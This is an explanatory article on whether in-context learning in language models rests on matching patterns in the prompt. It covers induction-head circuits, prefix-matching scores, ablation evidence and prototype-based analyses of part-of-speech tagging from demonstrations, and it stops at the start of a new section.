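# Whether in-context learning in language models rests on matching patterns in the prompt, and what that means for generalisation

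## In-context learning and the different senses of matching

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. It learns to do this in training, which adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In-context learning is a model's ability to perform a task from examples or other text in its prompt while the weights stay fixed. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines it as learning that improves performance without gradient-based updates to the model's parameters. The prompt changes only the model's activations, the temporary internal values produced as it processes the text. A worked example in the prompt is called a demonstration, and the new item the model must answer is called the test input.

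The following prompt has three demonstrations and a test input:

```
green diamond → dax
purple circle → fep
purple diamond → fep
green circle →
```

A person would probably answer "dax", reasoning that green things are daxes. The objects and labels follow *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021), which uses arbitrary names so that the categories are new to both people and machines. Since neither word means anything, a model can only get the link between green and "dax" from the prompt.

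The term "in-context learning" comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3. They typically gave the model 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into its context window. In a footnote on the word "learning", they left open whether the model learns new tasks from the prompt or simply recognises patterns it saw in training.

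Some later authors use "in-context learning" more broadly. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to any sequence task in which the best predictor given the earlier items outperforms the best predictor given only the current item and its position. This includes working out what "it" refers to in a sentence, and storing an item and repeating it later. The dispute about matching mostly concerns a narrower case, in which the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs and the model must complete another pair.

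### How information moves through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4's tokenizer, for instance, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). An invented word like "dax" may well be split too, but we can safely treat each word and each arrow in the example as one token.

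Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The transformer chapter in an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) describes this process as a residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every component reads from this vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The answer to the example prompt therefore depends on the vector that has accumulated at the last arrow after the final layer.

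Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. In each head, the current position $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, and every position $j$ up to and including $i$ produces a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. All of these come from multiplying the residual-stream vector at that position by matrices fixed in training. The head then computes

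$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when query and key fit each other, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier position, the head in effect copies that position's value vector. One more matrix multiplication follows, and the result goes into the residual stream at position $i$.

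Attention is always a kind of matching, but the content of the vectors changes between layers. In early layers, the vector at "circle" mostly reflects the word itself. In later layers, it may encode a round green object, because earlier heads have already brought in "green". The same arithmetic can match spellings in one layer and meanings in another, so we can conclude very little just from finding that a model looks something up in its prompt.

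Ablation and activation patching help to show what a component contributes. Both rely on the principle, stated in the course slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025), that a component is important if changing or removing it changes the model's behaviour. In ablation, the researcher replaces a head's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measures what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the example prompt and again on a copy with "dax" and "fep" exchanged, then takes an activation from one run and inserts it at the same place in the other. If the answer flips, that activation carried information about which label belongs to which objects. The usual measure is the change in the probability of the answer between the patched and unpatched runs. Ablation can show that the model relies on a component but is a poor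 guide to what information the component carries, so researchers use patching for that.

### Four things a model could do with the demonstrations

Token matching means finding an earlier occurrence of the same token and reusing what followed it. The example prompt ends in an arrow. Earlier arrows were followed by "dax" once and "fep" twice, so the simplest version favours "fep". A version that matches two tokens at a time finds "circle →" in the second demonstration and also returns "fep". Induction heads do this kind of copying. They are attention heads that attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one and raise that token's probability. A paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on model internals, proposed that induction heads are the source of most in-context learning.

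In class matching, the model finds demonstrations whose inputs it represents as the same kind of thing as the test input, and reuses their labels. The inputs don't need to share any words. "Emerald rhombus" has no token in common with "green diamond", but a model that represents the two phrases alike would answer "dax". The green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep, so class matching produces a tie if both features have equal weight.

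Task selection uses the demonstrations to pick out a task that the model already learned in training. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave an early account along these lines, in which the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. In probabilities,

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

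where $c$ runs over the concepts available from training. The demonstrations shift weight among these concepts and do not add any. On the example prompt, a model might recognise that somebody is sorting objects by colour, but nothing in its training ties "dax" to green. Pure task selection would produce "green", or a guess if the model had to choose between the two labels.

Task selection becomes visible when the labels are familiar. Suppose the demonstrations label every green object "purple" and every purple object "green", and the test input is "green diamond", which exactly repeats an earlier example. Looking up that example and following the demonstrated rule both give "purple", but a model that has only recognised the task as colour naming answers "green". *When Context Misleads* (2026) builds a benchmark on this idea. Its demonstrations follow a made-up rule $P$, the test input calls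 for the answer under the real-world rule $R$, and the two answers must differ: $P(x) \neq R(x)$. The score is the share of real-world answers among all responses that match either rule. Most studies with exchanged labels instead count following the prompt as correct, so a model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other while behaving the same way on both.

Rule inference means using the demonstrations to work out a mapping that also holds for inputs unlike them. In the example, the obvious rule is that colour determines the label and shape is irrelevant, so the green circle is a dax.

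| Test input | Token matching | Class matching | Task selection | Rule inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green diamond | dax | dax | a guess | dax |
| emerald rhombus | only the arrow matches; leans to fep | dax | a guess | dax |
| green circle | fep | a tie, if colour and shape weigh the same | a guess | dax |
| green diamond, with "purple" and "green" as exchanged labels | purple | purple | green | purple |

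The predictions for the green circle are less clear-cut than they look in the table, because a model that happens to weigh colour more heavily than shape would answer "dax" by class matching alone. Dasgupta and colleagues address this by comparing two sets of examples, one with the line "purple diamond → fep" and one without it. Without the line, colour and shape predict the labels equally well, so the answer for the green circle shows which feature the learner already favours. Adding the line shows that feps come in both shapes, so a learner looking for a rule can tell that shape doesn't determine the label. The line doesn't help a learner that goes by overall resemblance, because a purple diamond shares neither colour nor shape with a green circle. A shift towards "dax" when the line is added therefore indicates rule inference.

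Dasgupta and colleagues devised the comparison for systems that learn by training. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) applied it to prompts in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, using colour and shape words as inputs and nonsense words as labels. In the example above, the labels are uneven, with "fep" appearing twice and "dax" once. In their controlled experiments with artificial data, Chan and colleagues balanced the labels by showing the item with the rarer label twice, though this would also push a model that adds up resemblances over all demonstrations towards "dax". They also ran those experiments without the repetition.

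Balancing also cannot change the fact that the three demonstrations fit several rules. One is "green diamonds are daxes and everything else is a fep", under which the green circle is a fep. Another is "colour words of five letters go with dax". Rule inference predicts "dax" only if the model prefers rules that use few features, which is how both Chan and colleagues and Dasgupta and colleagues define rule-based behaviour. A model that answers "fep" may have inferred a rule that fits the demonstrations but is not the one the experimenter had in mind.

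### Three kinds of novelty

Suppose the prompt had forty demonstrations, each made by drawing a colour and a shape at random. A forty-first draw would be a new input of a familiar kind. A test input such as "lettuce" or "a ring the colour of grass" is generated differently from the demonstrations, although the rule about green still applies to it. Statisticians call this a distribution shift. A new task differs from both because the model has to apply a mapping it did not see in training, such as one where the label depends on whether the colour word is longer than the shape word.

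*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for AI agents that operate computers and a simulated two-armed robot. Each agent gets a rule, as text or as a video demonstration, and must follow it at one of three levels. "Replay" restores the demonstrated situation exactly. "Resample" draws a new instance from the same distribution in the same environment. "Relocate" keeps the goal and the rule but changes the surroundings to an application with another layout, or to a robot with a different arm on a table with different friction. Every task also has three versions of its rule, each requiring different behaviour in the same situation. An agent acting from habit can therefore satisfy at most one version, and the exchanged colour labels provide the same check on a smaller scale.

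The green circle falls between these categories. Its parts are familiar, but if the experimenter deliberately withheld that one combination, the demonstrations and the test input came from different sources, which is already a mild distribution shift.

Novelty also depends on what an input or task is compared with. "Lettuce" is unusual relative to the demonstrations but ordinary relative to the training data. Whether a task is new depends only on the training data, which developers seldom publish in full. Invented labels make only part of a task new, since a model that has never seen "dax" paired with green has still encountered sorting by colour in training. Brown and colleagues therefore described a spectrum. At one end, the training data contains examples from the same distribution as the test. Further along, the model recognises a known task in a new format, and at the far end it learns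 a skill from scratch. They thought that translation must be learned in training, but that unscrambling words or defining nonsense words was more likely to be learned from the prompt.

Token matching can fail even when a new input comes from the same distribution as the demonstrations, because it may contain a word that none of them used. Class matching works as long as the model represents the new input as the same kind of thing as some demonstration, but there is no general way to tell in advance how different an input can be before this fails. Task selection can be very robust to unusual inputs because it uses an ability learned over the whole of training, but it fails when the task itself is new. If an experiment varies only the inputs, researchers could easily mistake task selection for rule inference.

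### Answers inside and outside the prompt

In an extractive task the answer appears somewhere in the prompt, while in an abstractive task it does not. The example is extractive, since both labels appear in the prompt. An abstractive task might have the demonstrations "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo" and the test input "Kenya". The model can't copy "Nairobi" from the prompt, so it has to infer the relation from the demonstrations and recall the fact from its weights.

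Lampinen and colleagues make a related distinction between functions that assign arbitrary labels case by case, such as 1 for dogs and 2 for cats, and functions defined by a single relation, such as "the capital of". The two distinctions often coincide, but not always. For example, "choose the second word of the list" is a single relation, yet its answer is always in the prompt.

A correct answer on an abstractive task rules out token matching and class matching as complete explanations, since both can only reuse what the demonstrations contain. Task selection could still explain the answer, and is a strong candidate in the Kenya example. One proposal is that the model represents the selected task as a function vector, a compact encoding that researchers can transfer to another prompt to trigger the task there. Success on an extractive task is less informative, because a model that inferred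 the rule outputs the same "dax" as one that copied it.

### Why "matching or learning" is not yet a question

Millière and Buckner discuss Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses like an adult by looking up every reply in a vast stored list. Although its replies are faultless, most philosophers deny that it is intelligent, because of how it produces them. Millière and Buckner suggest treating such lookup as a null hypothesis about language models, to be refuted with evidence. But they also defend the view that sufficiently flexible copying of abstract patterns could be a basis for intelligence. If so, saying that a system only copies patterns may be true without being a criticism, depending on how abstract the patterns are.

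The word "learning" is used just as loosely. On the textbook definition, a model that repeats "dax" after a second "green diamond" has learned something in context, because the earlier line improved its prediction. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) are stricter in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They separate task recognition, in which a model identifies a task and applies what it already knew, from task learning, in which it captures a pairing of inputs and labels that it did not meet in training. This distinction isolates task selection but groups class matching with rule inference, since both can attach "dax" to an object that the prompt never mentioned. Two researchers could agree on every fact about a model that matches by class and still disagree about whether to call what it does learning or pattern matching.

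A model may also do different things on different prompts. Brown and colleagues expected GPT-3's place on their spectrum to vary from task to task, and Lampinen and colleagues say that several processes might run at once and interfere with each other. In that case, a single answer from the model, "dax" or "fep", could result from two of them competing.

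## How induction heads copy from earlier text

Researchers understand token matching better than any other way a model could use its prompt. In small models, they can trace it down to individual weights. Two attention heads in different layers carry out the matching. Together they form a circuit, a group of components that performs one computation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

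### The circuit, step by step

Take the sequence A B C D A, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token. The model has reached the second A and must predict the next token. An induction circuit predicts B, as follows:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the position just before it and copies over the identity of that token. The residual stream at B now encodes two facts: this token is B, and A came before it. The residual stream at C encodes C and the preceding B, and so on.
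2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A produces a query that encodes A. Its keys come from the "came before" part of each residual stream, not from the token at that position. The key at B therefore encodes A and fits the query, so most of the attention goes to B.
3. The value vector at B encodes B itself. The head writes this into the residual stream at the second A, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

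An induction head's attention score $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the token before position $j$ matches the current token, $x_{j-1} = x_i$. The value $v_j$ carries $x_j$, the token at position $j$, so the head copies the token that followed the earlier match. The circuit does not depend on which tokens these are, so it also works on pairs that never occurred together in training.

A single layer isn't enough, because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions involved. Before any attention has taken place, the vector at B contains nothing about A. As Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, put it, B and the second A initially share no information. A one-layer head could attend from the second A to the first, but it would then copy A. Some earlier component has to move information between neighbouring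 positions first. (A sufficiently wide single layer can get around this, but the width has to grow exponentially.)

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a variant of this mechanism in GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. In this variant, the early head attends from the second A back to the first and copies its position number. The induction head then adds one to that number and attends to the token at that position.

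Olsson and colleagues also published a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's researchers used two-layer models without feed-forward blocks (the small networks that normally follow attention in each layer and process each position separately) and replaced the heads' real attention with idealised versions. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, exact matching on one token, plus some attention to the first token of the text, recovered only about 65%, and matching on two tokens in a row added another 10%. Even in a model this small, the three steps above leave out roughly a third of what the induction head contributes.

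### The prefix-matching score

Working out a circuit from the weights is much harder in a large model, so researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head if it does two things when the model reads a repeated random sequence of tokens. It attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying).

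The prefix-matching score measures the first property. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, define it for a sequence of $n$ random tokens that appears twice in a row:

$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha_{i,\;i-(n-1)}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. Suppose $n = 4$ and the model reads K M T R K M T R. At the second K, in position 5, an induction head should attend to the M in position 2, which followed the first K. At positions 6, 7 and 8, it should attend to positions 3, 4 and 5. If the head gives these four targets weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, its score is 3.2/4 = 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly over every position so far would score about 0.16. With the more usual $n = 50$, that baseline falls to about 0.014, so a high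 score is very unlikely to be an accident.

The tokens are random so that knowledge of ordinary language does not help. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Dursley" after "Mrs" simply because a surname is plausible there.

The prefix-matching score doesn't measure what the head does with the information, so copying needs a separate test. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. A high score also doesn't show how the head finds its target, because the position-shifting variant in GPT-2 would produce the same attention pattern.

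### The case from 2022

Olsson and colleagues did not define in-context learning by accuracy on demonstrations. They used a broader measure based on loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Their score is

$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

where $L_{500}$ and $L_{50}$ are the average losses at the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. Later tokens are easier to predict because more text precedes them, so the score is negative, and a larger drop means that the model makes more use of the context. A drop of 0.4 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50.

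They tracked this score in 34 transformers, the largest of which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the drop grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared abruptly in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump. One-layer models formed no induction heads and had no such bump, and their in-context score never improved much.

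The predictions that changed most were the ones an induction head would affect. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at completing "The Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

All of this evidence is correlational. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that the window might be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. For the large models, they had only about 15 snapshots from the whole of training, so the coincidence in timing is weaker evidence there.

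One experiment went further by changing the architecture. In "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key of a position with the key of the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(a)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(a))\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets the number $a$ and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. This gives a single layer the information that normally requires a previous-token head. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models should now show it, and they did. Two-layer models showed it earlier than before. This is good evidence that the ability to match on the preceding token is what one-layer models lack, although it doesn't exclude further mechanisms in bigger models.

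The strongest evidence came from ablation. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from the small models, making more than 50,000 removals across different stages of training. In their main version, they kept all attention patterns the same as in the intact model, so removing a head affected only the content that later heads passed on. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning by their measure came from induction heads. This result is easy to interpret because the output of these models is close to a sum of what each head contributes.

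In small models with feed-forward blocks, ablations still showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues called the evidence only suggestive that the heads account for most of it. A feed-forward block can depend on several heads, so the damage from removing one head no longer equals that head's contribution. They ran no ablations on the full-scale models because doing so would have taken too much compute. Their claim about large models therefore rested on the timing, a few examples of individual heads, and the similarity of training curves between small and large models.

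The score is also a doubtful guide to few-shot ability, because after the window it was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, although the large model is far better at almost everything. Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins. Later work has criticised the score directly.

### From identical tokens to similar ones

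Literal copying lowers the loss on names and stock phrases, but it helps little when the prompt is a set of demonstrations. The test input is usually new, and a head that matches only the arrow before the answer can at best reproduce the most common label, as with "fep" for the green circle. To argue that induction heads perform few-shot tasks as well as improve prediction late in a text, Olsson and colleagues needed heads that also match text that is similar but not identical.

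"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] is a special case of [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B in the model's internal representation. The circuit would stay the same, but the vectors it compares would encode meanings instead of particular words. It would then be a nearest-neighbour method, finding the most similar earlier case and reusing its outcome.

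Olsson and colleagues' evidence was a handful of heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. When the model read a sentence in English, then French, then German, one of these heads attended to the word in the earlier version that should come next in the translation, even where the word order differed. On random repeated tokens, the same head had a prefix-matching score of 0.85. Its copying score was only 0.20, and they guessed that later layers process its output further.

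Another head handled something close to a few-shot task. Each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination of categories, as in "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories, compared with about a quarter if its attention were spread evenly. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current one but had a different combination. Its prefix-matching score was 0.94, so it is an induction head by the behavioural definition.

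These examples make loose matching plausible, but they can't show how common it is. Olsson and colleagues picked the heads by hand and did not test whether the model could still do the task with them removed, and they rated this evidence as "plausibility" only. They also left open why the same head does both literal copying and loose matching. It might run a general similarity search that reduces to literal copying when the tokens are random, or it might read raw tokens along one route and the more abstract output of earlier layers along another. Later experiments on heads that match by class test the idea much more directly.

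### How the circuit forms

Copying helps a model predict text only if the text repeats itself, and more recently Aoyama and colleagues measured how much repetition induction heads need to form. They trained 60 small two-layer models on artificial text, controlling frequency, the share of tokens that are the second A in a pattern A B … A, and reliability, how often B then follows again. At a frequency of 10%, induction heads formed at every reliability they tried above 20%. At a reliability of 10%, none formed at any frequency they tried. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency in their fitted formula.

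On natural text, they could predict when the heads would appear from the batch size $B$ (how many text segments the model sees per update of its weights) and the context size $C$ (how long each segment is):

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

where $N$ is the number of training tokens. With segments of 1,024 tokens, a batch of 16 gives about 46 million tokens and a batch of 512 gives about 407 million. The second model needs more text but fewer updates, about 780 instead of 2,800. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, which fits the earlier observation that models of very different sizes go through the change at a similar point.

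Muşat and colleagues studied mathematically how the induction circuit forms in a simplified two-layer transformer. The model receives a list of random items with labels and must output the label of the item repeated at the end. They proved that, under idealised training conditions, 19 numbers are enough to describe all the weights throughout training. In their experiments, only three of these grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label that now carries a matching item, and the third outputs that label. Together, these three make up the induction circuit. They always emerge in the same order, and the time this takes grows with the square of the context length.

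That last result seems to conflict with Aoyama and colleagues, who found that induction heads form after fewer updates when contexts are longer. They discuss a similar conflict with another artificial recall task and attribute it to differences in the data. In natural language, a longer context supplies more tokens per update and more repetition, while in a recall task it mainly adds distracting items. The same explanation would fit here.

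Real models are also more complicated than the simplified one. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a small model in which two previous-token heads and two induction heads work together. Its sensitivity to repeated patterns began rising slowly at about 2,000 training steps and rose rapidly only later. In models with about a billion active parameters, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens on one web dataset and about 6 billion on another. These figures are for the completed circuit, which first appears earlier. The same models also develop attention sinks, where heads direct much of their attention to the first token of the text. On the first dataset, sink formation reached its halfway point only after 264 billion tokens in one model and 419 billion in another. Describing attention as becoming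 organised in a single phase change is therefore misleading.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, addressed the causal question by changing the training data. For models of 14 to 160 million parameters, they estimated how strongly each training text pushed a head towards induction. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and strings of repeated nonsense. They then retrained the models with at most 10% of the texts removed or duplicated. Induction heads formed later when influential texts were removed and earlier when they were duplicated, but changing the same number of random texts had no such effect. The drop in loss from early to late tokens shrank or grew along with the heads.

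This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in time, but the intervention acts on the texts and not on the heads. Repetitive text may well train other components that help late in a document, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. The intervention also affected how quickly the models reached their induction scores, which ended up similar either way. Because their measure is again a difference in token loss, few-shot ability could still depend on other components. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found little overlap between induction heads and the heads that carry function vectors.

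### How widely the circuit turns up

Induction heads are a standard example in research on model internals, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use them as a case study in three chapters of their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Similar circuits appear outside language. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) studied transformers that predict cellular automata, grids whose cells change according to the states of their neighbours. One layer gathers a cell's neighbourhood and the next matches it against earlier neighbourhoods, which lets the model predict automata with rules it did not see in training. Recognising repetition may not require attention. Mamba, a language model that updates a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens, also recognises repeated patterns, though it needs longer contexts than transformers do, according to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models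 via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026).

Induction heads are easier to find than it is to show how much a model depends on them. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested eight small open models and found that each had a head with a prefix-matching score between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 by chance. In three of the models, removing the top head clearly hurt performance on an artificial copying task more than removing random heads did, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did about as much damage, or more. In a 70-million-parameter model, the in-context score fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head.

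A feed-forward block cannot fetch anything from earlier positions, so it cannot find the match itself. Removing an entire block also takes out much more of the model than removing one head. Still, the task was pure copying, where the induction head should matter most, and the head clearly does not do the copying alone. The weak results in GPT-2 could mean that other induction heads compensate when one is missing, and removing a single head cannot rule this out.

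Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, studied SpiritLM, a version of the language model Llama-2-7B trained further on speech, which it represents as 25-millisecond tokens. The prompt showed written sentences followed by recordings of them, and the model had to speak a new sentence. A single demonstration clearly helped, even when it shared no words with the test sentence. Removing the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on speech tokens all at once took away the model's ability to learn the task from demonstrations, while removing 50 random heads did little harm. Removing the heads that attended most to non-matching tokens slightly improved performance. However, removing the prefix-matching heads could have much the same effect if some of them are necessary for producing speech in general.

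Pouw and colleagues also varied what the demonstration had in common with the test sentence. Shared words improved the output, but words with similar meanings did not. Literal token matching, unlike loose matching, predicts this pattern. Earlier work on text models found that demonstrations close in meaning to the test input do help, so the speech result may not carry over to written prompts.

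## Whether demonstrations form a conceptual space

A model that matches by meaning needs some measure of how alike two inputs are. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Are Structural Concepts Universal in Transformer Language Models?*, suggested that demonstrations provide one by establishing a conceptual space. In this space, the model's internal vectors for items of the same kind lie close together, so a new item's position indicates its kind. Their evidence came from Meta's LLaMA-7B, which labelled the words in its own demonstrations almost perfectly but did much worse on new sentences. They thought this agreed with Olsson and colleagues' proposal that models learn to match patterns in the prompt.

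### Classifying by distance to a prototype

The prototype of a category is the average of the vectors for its examples. If $D_k$ is the set of examples in category $k$, then its prototype $c_k$, and the probability that a new vector $x$ belongs to the category, are

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{x_i \in D_k} x_i, \qquad p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(x, c_k))}{\sum_{k'} \exp(-d(x, c_{k'}))}$$

where $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance. The most probable category is always the one with the nearest prototype.

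Suppose the vectors had only two entries. The nouns in the demonstrations are "dog" at (0, 0) and "walk", as in "a long walk", at (2, 0). The verbs are "eat" at (4, 1) and "run" at (3, −1). The noun prototype is (1, 0) and the verb prototype is (3.5, 0). A new word at (1.5, 0) has a squared distance of 0.25 from the noun prototype and 4 from the verb prototype, so the probability that it is a noun is $e^{-0.25}/(e^{-0.25}+e^{-4}) \approx 0.98$.

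Xu and colleagues first applied this method without demonstrations in the prompt, using LLaMA-7B on 20 languages and mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google, on 43. They trained a linear transformation of the models' vectors to bring out the categories. Word classes such as noun and verb separated well, and the distances between the prototypes followed a similar pattern across languages. So both models already represented grammatical classes without being shown tagged sentences. For the experiment with demonstrations, Xu and colleagues used the model's vectors without the transformation. This test was stricter because no extra training could separate the categories.

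### Tagging words from nine demonstrations

Each prompt contained nine sentences, each with a copy in which every word had a part-of-speech tag. The 17 tags come from Universal Dependencies, a scheme for annotating grammar consistently across languages. The model then received another sentence and tagged it one word at a time, with its earlier tags kept in the prompt. Xu and colleagues chose the nine sentences at random, covering all the tags where possible, and averaged the results over ten runs.

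They also varied the labels, using the standard tags, the same tags shuffled, the letters A to Q, and ordinary words. With the shuffled tags, they labelled every noun "CCONJ", the standard tag for a conjunction such as "and".

In the first test, the model had to re-tag the English demonstrations from its prompt. Xu and colleagues recorded its tags and the vector from which it produced each one. They then computed a prototype for each category from these vectors and checked whether each vector was nearest to the prototype for the correct category.

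| Labels | Tag for a noun | Correct by prompting | Correct by nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tags | NOUN | 99.4% | 92.7% |
| Shuffled tags | CCONJ | 99.4% | 93.5% |
| Letters | H | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Words | noun | 99.2% | 96.1% |

Accuracy fell markedly on sentences that were not among the demonstrations, and could fall further when the demonstrations were in English and the test sentence was in another language. The model had organised its demonstrations well by this measure, but could not reliably extend that organisation to new sentences.

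Xu and colleagues then tried to make up for this with a small two-layer network. They computed the prototypes from the repeated demonstrations as before, gave LLaMA-7B new sentences after the same demonstrations, and trained the network to move each new word's vector towards the correct prototype. The training minimised $-\log p(k \mid x)$ for the correct tag $k$ and left LLaMA's weights unchanged. They trained the network on Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French and Russian, with different demonstrations each time, then used it on other languages without further training. Accuracy rose considerably, whether or not the demonstrations and the test sentence shared a language. Xu and colleagues expected that training on more varied languages would help further, especially for languages unlike these five, such as Japanese.

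### Why the repeated demonstrations are weak evidence

When a test sentence repeats a demonstration, the prompt already contains the correct tag for every word, and an induction head can copy it. If "walk" appears once as a noun and once as a verb, a head that matches a few of the preceding words can still find the right tag. Copying doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it predicts about the same accuracy for all four forms, and the scores from prompting differ by only 0.7 percentage points. Copying also predicts the fall in accuracy on new sentences, since nine sentences contain few of the words in any other text. The scores around 99% therefore give no reason to prefer a conceptual space over copying as the explanation. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the test sentence out of the demonstrations.

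Another weakness of the prototype scores is that each prototype includes the vectors it is then used to classify. In the two-dimensional example, "walk" has a squared distance of 1 from the noun prototype and 2.25 from the verb prototype, so the method correctly classifies it as a noun. But including "walk" moved the noun prototype towards the verbs. Without it, the noun prototype would be at "dog", a squared distance of 4 from "walk", and the method would classify "walk" as a verb. In a category with $n$ examples, including a vector in its own prototype multiplies its squared distance from that prototype by $((n-1)/n)^2$. For a tag that occurs only once in the nine sentences, the distance is zero and the classification is always correct.

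This matters more for long vectors. Suppose each category has ten vectors of random noise, each as long as LLaMA-7B's, with 4,096 independent entries of variance 1. On average, a vector's squared distance from its own prototype is 4,096 × (1 − 1/10) ≈ 3,686, and from any other prototype it is 4,096 × (1 + 1/10) ≈ 4,506. The gap is roughly ten times as large as the chance variation in these distances, so nearly every vector would be closest to its own category's prototype, even though the categories are meaningless. Real vectors vary along far fewer directions, so the effect should be smaller in LLaMA-7B, but 92.7% is clearly not comparable with a guessing rate of one in 17. A fair baseline would repeat the calculation with the tags assigned to words at random, or leave each word out of its own prototype. Xu and colleagues reported neither for the demonstrations.

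Each vector came from the point just before the model produced a tag. The next token depends on this vector, so vectors that lead to "H" have to differ from vectors that lead to "P". The vectors would therefore form clusters even if the model had copied every label.

The differences between the label forms seem to fit this explanation. The standard and shuffled tags scored almost the same, and single letters scored highest. If grammar shaped the clusters, one might expect the standard tags to do best, or the form of the label to make no difference. ADJ, ADP and ADV all begin with AD and may share a first token, in which case the model would be in a similar state before producing any of them. Single letters don't have this problem. Xu and colleagues did not test this, so it remains a guess.

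The experiment still shows that averages alone can separate the model's states by label, whatever the labels are. The small network's result is probably more informative, because it recovered tags that LLaMA-7B had failed to produce. The vectors for new sentences must therefore have contained information about word class that the model wasn't using in its answers. The demonstrations may not have put that information there, since the network learned from labelled text in five languages, and the earlier part of the same work found word classes in LLaMA-7B without any demonstrations. Training a second network on vectors from prompts with no tagged examples would have shown how much the demonstrations added.

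The poor accuracy on new sentences also counts against the stronger claim that the model uses this space to classify. If it did, the vector for a new noun should usually be close to the noun prototype, and the extra network would have little to correct.

### Naming a concept from its description

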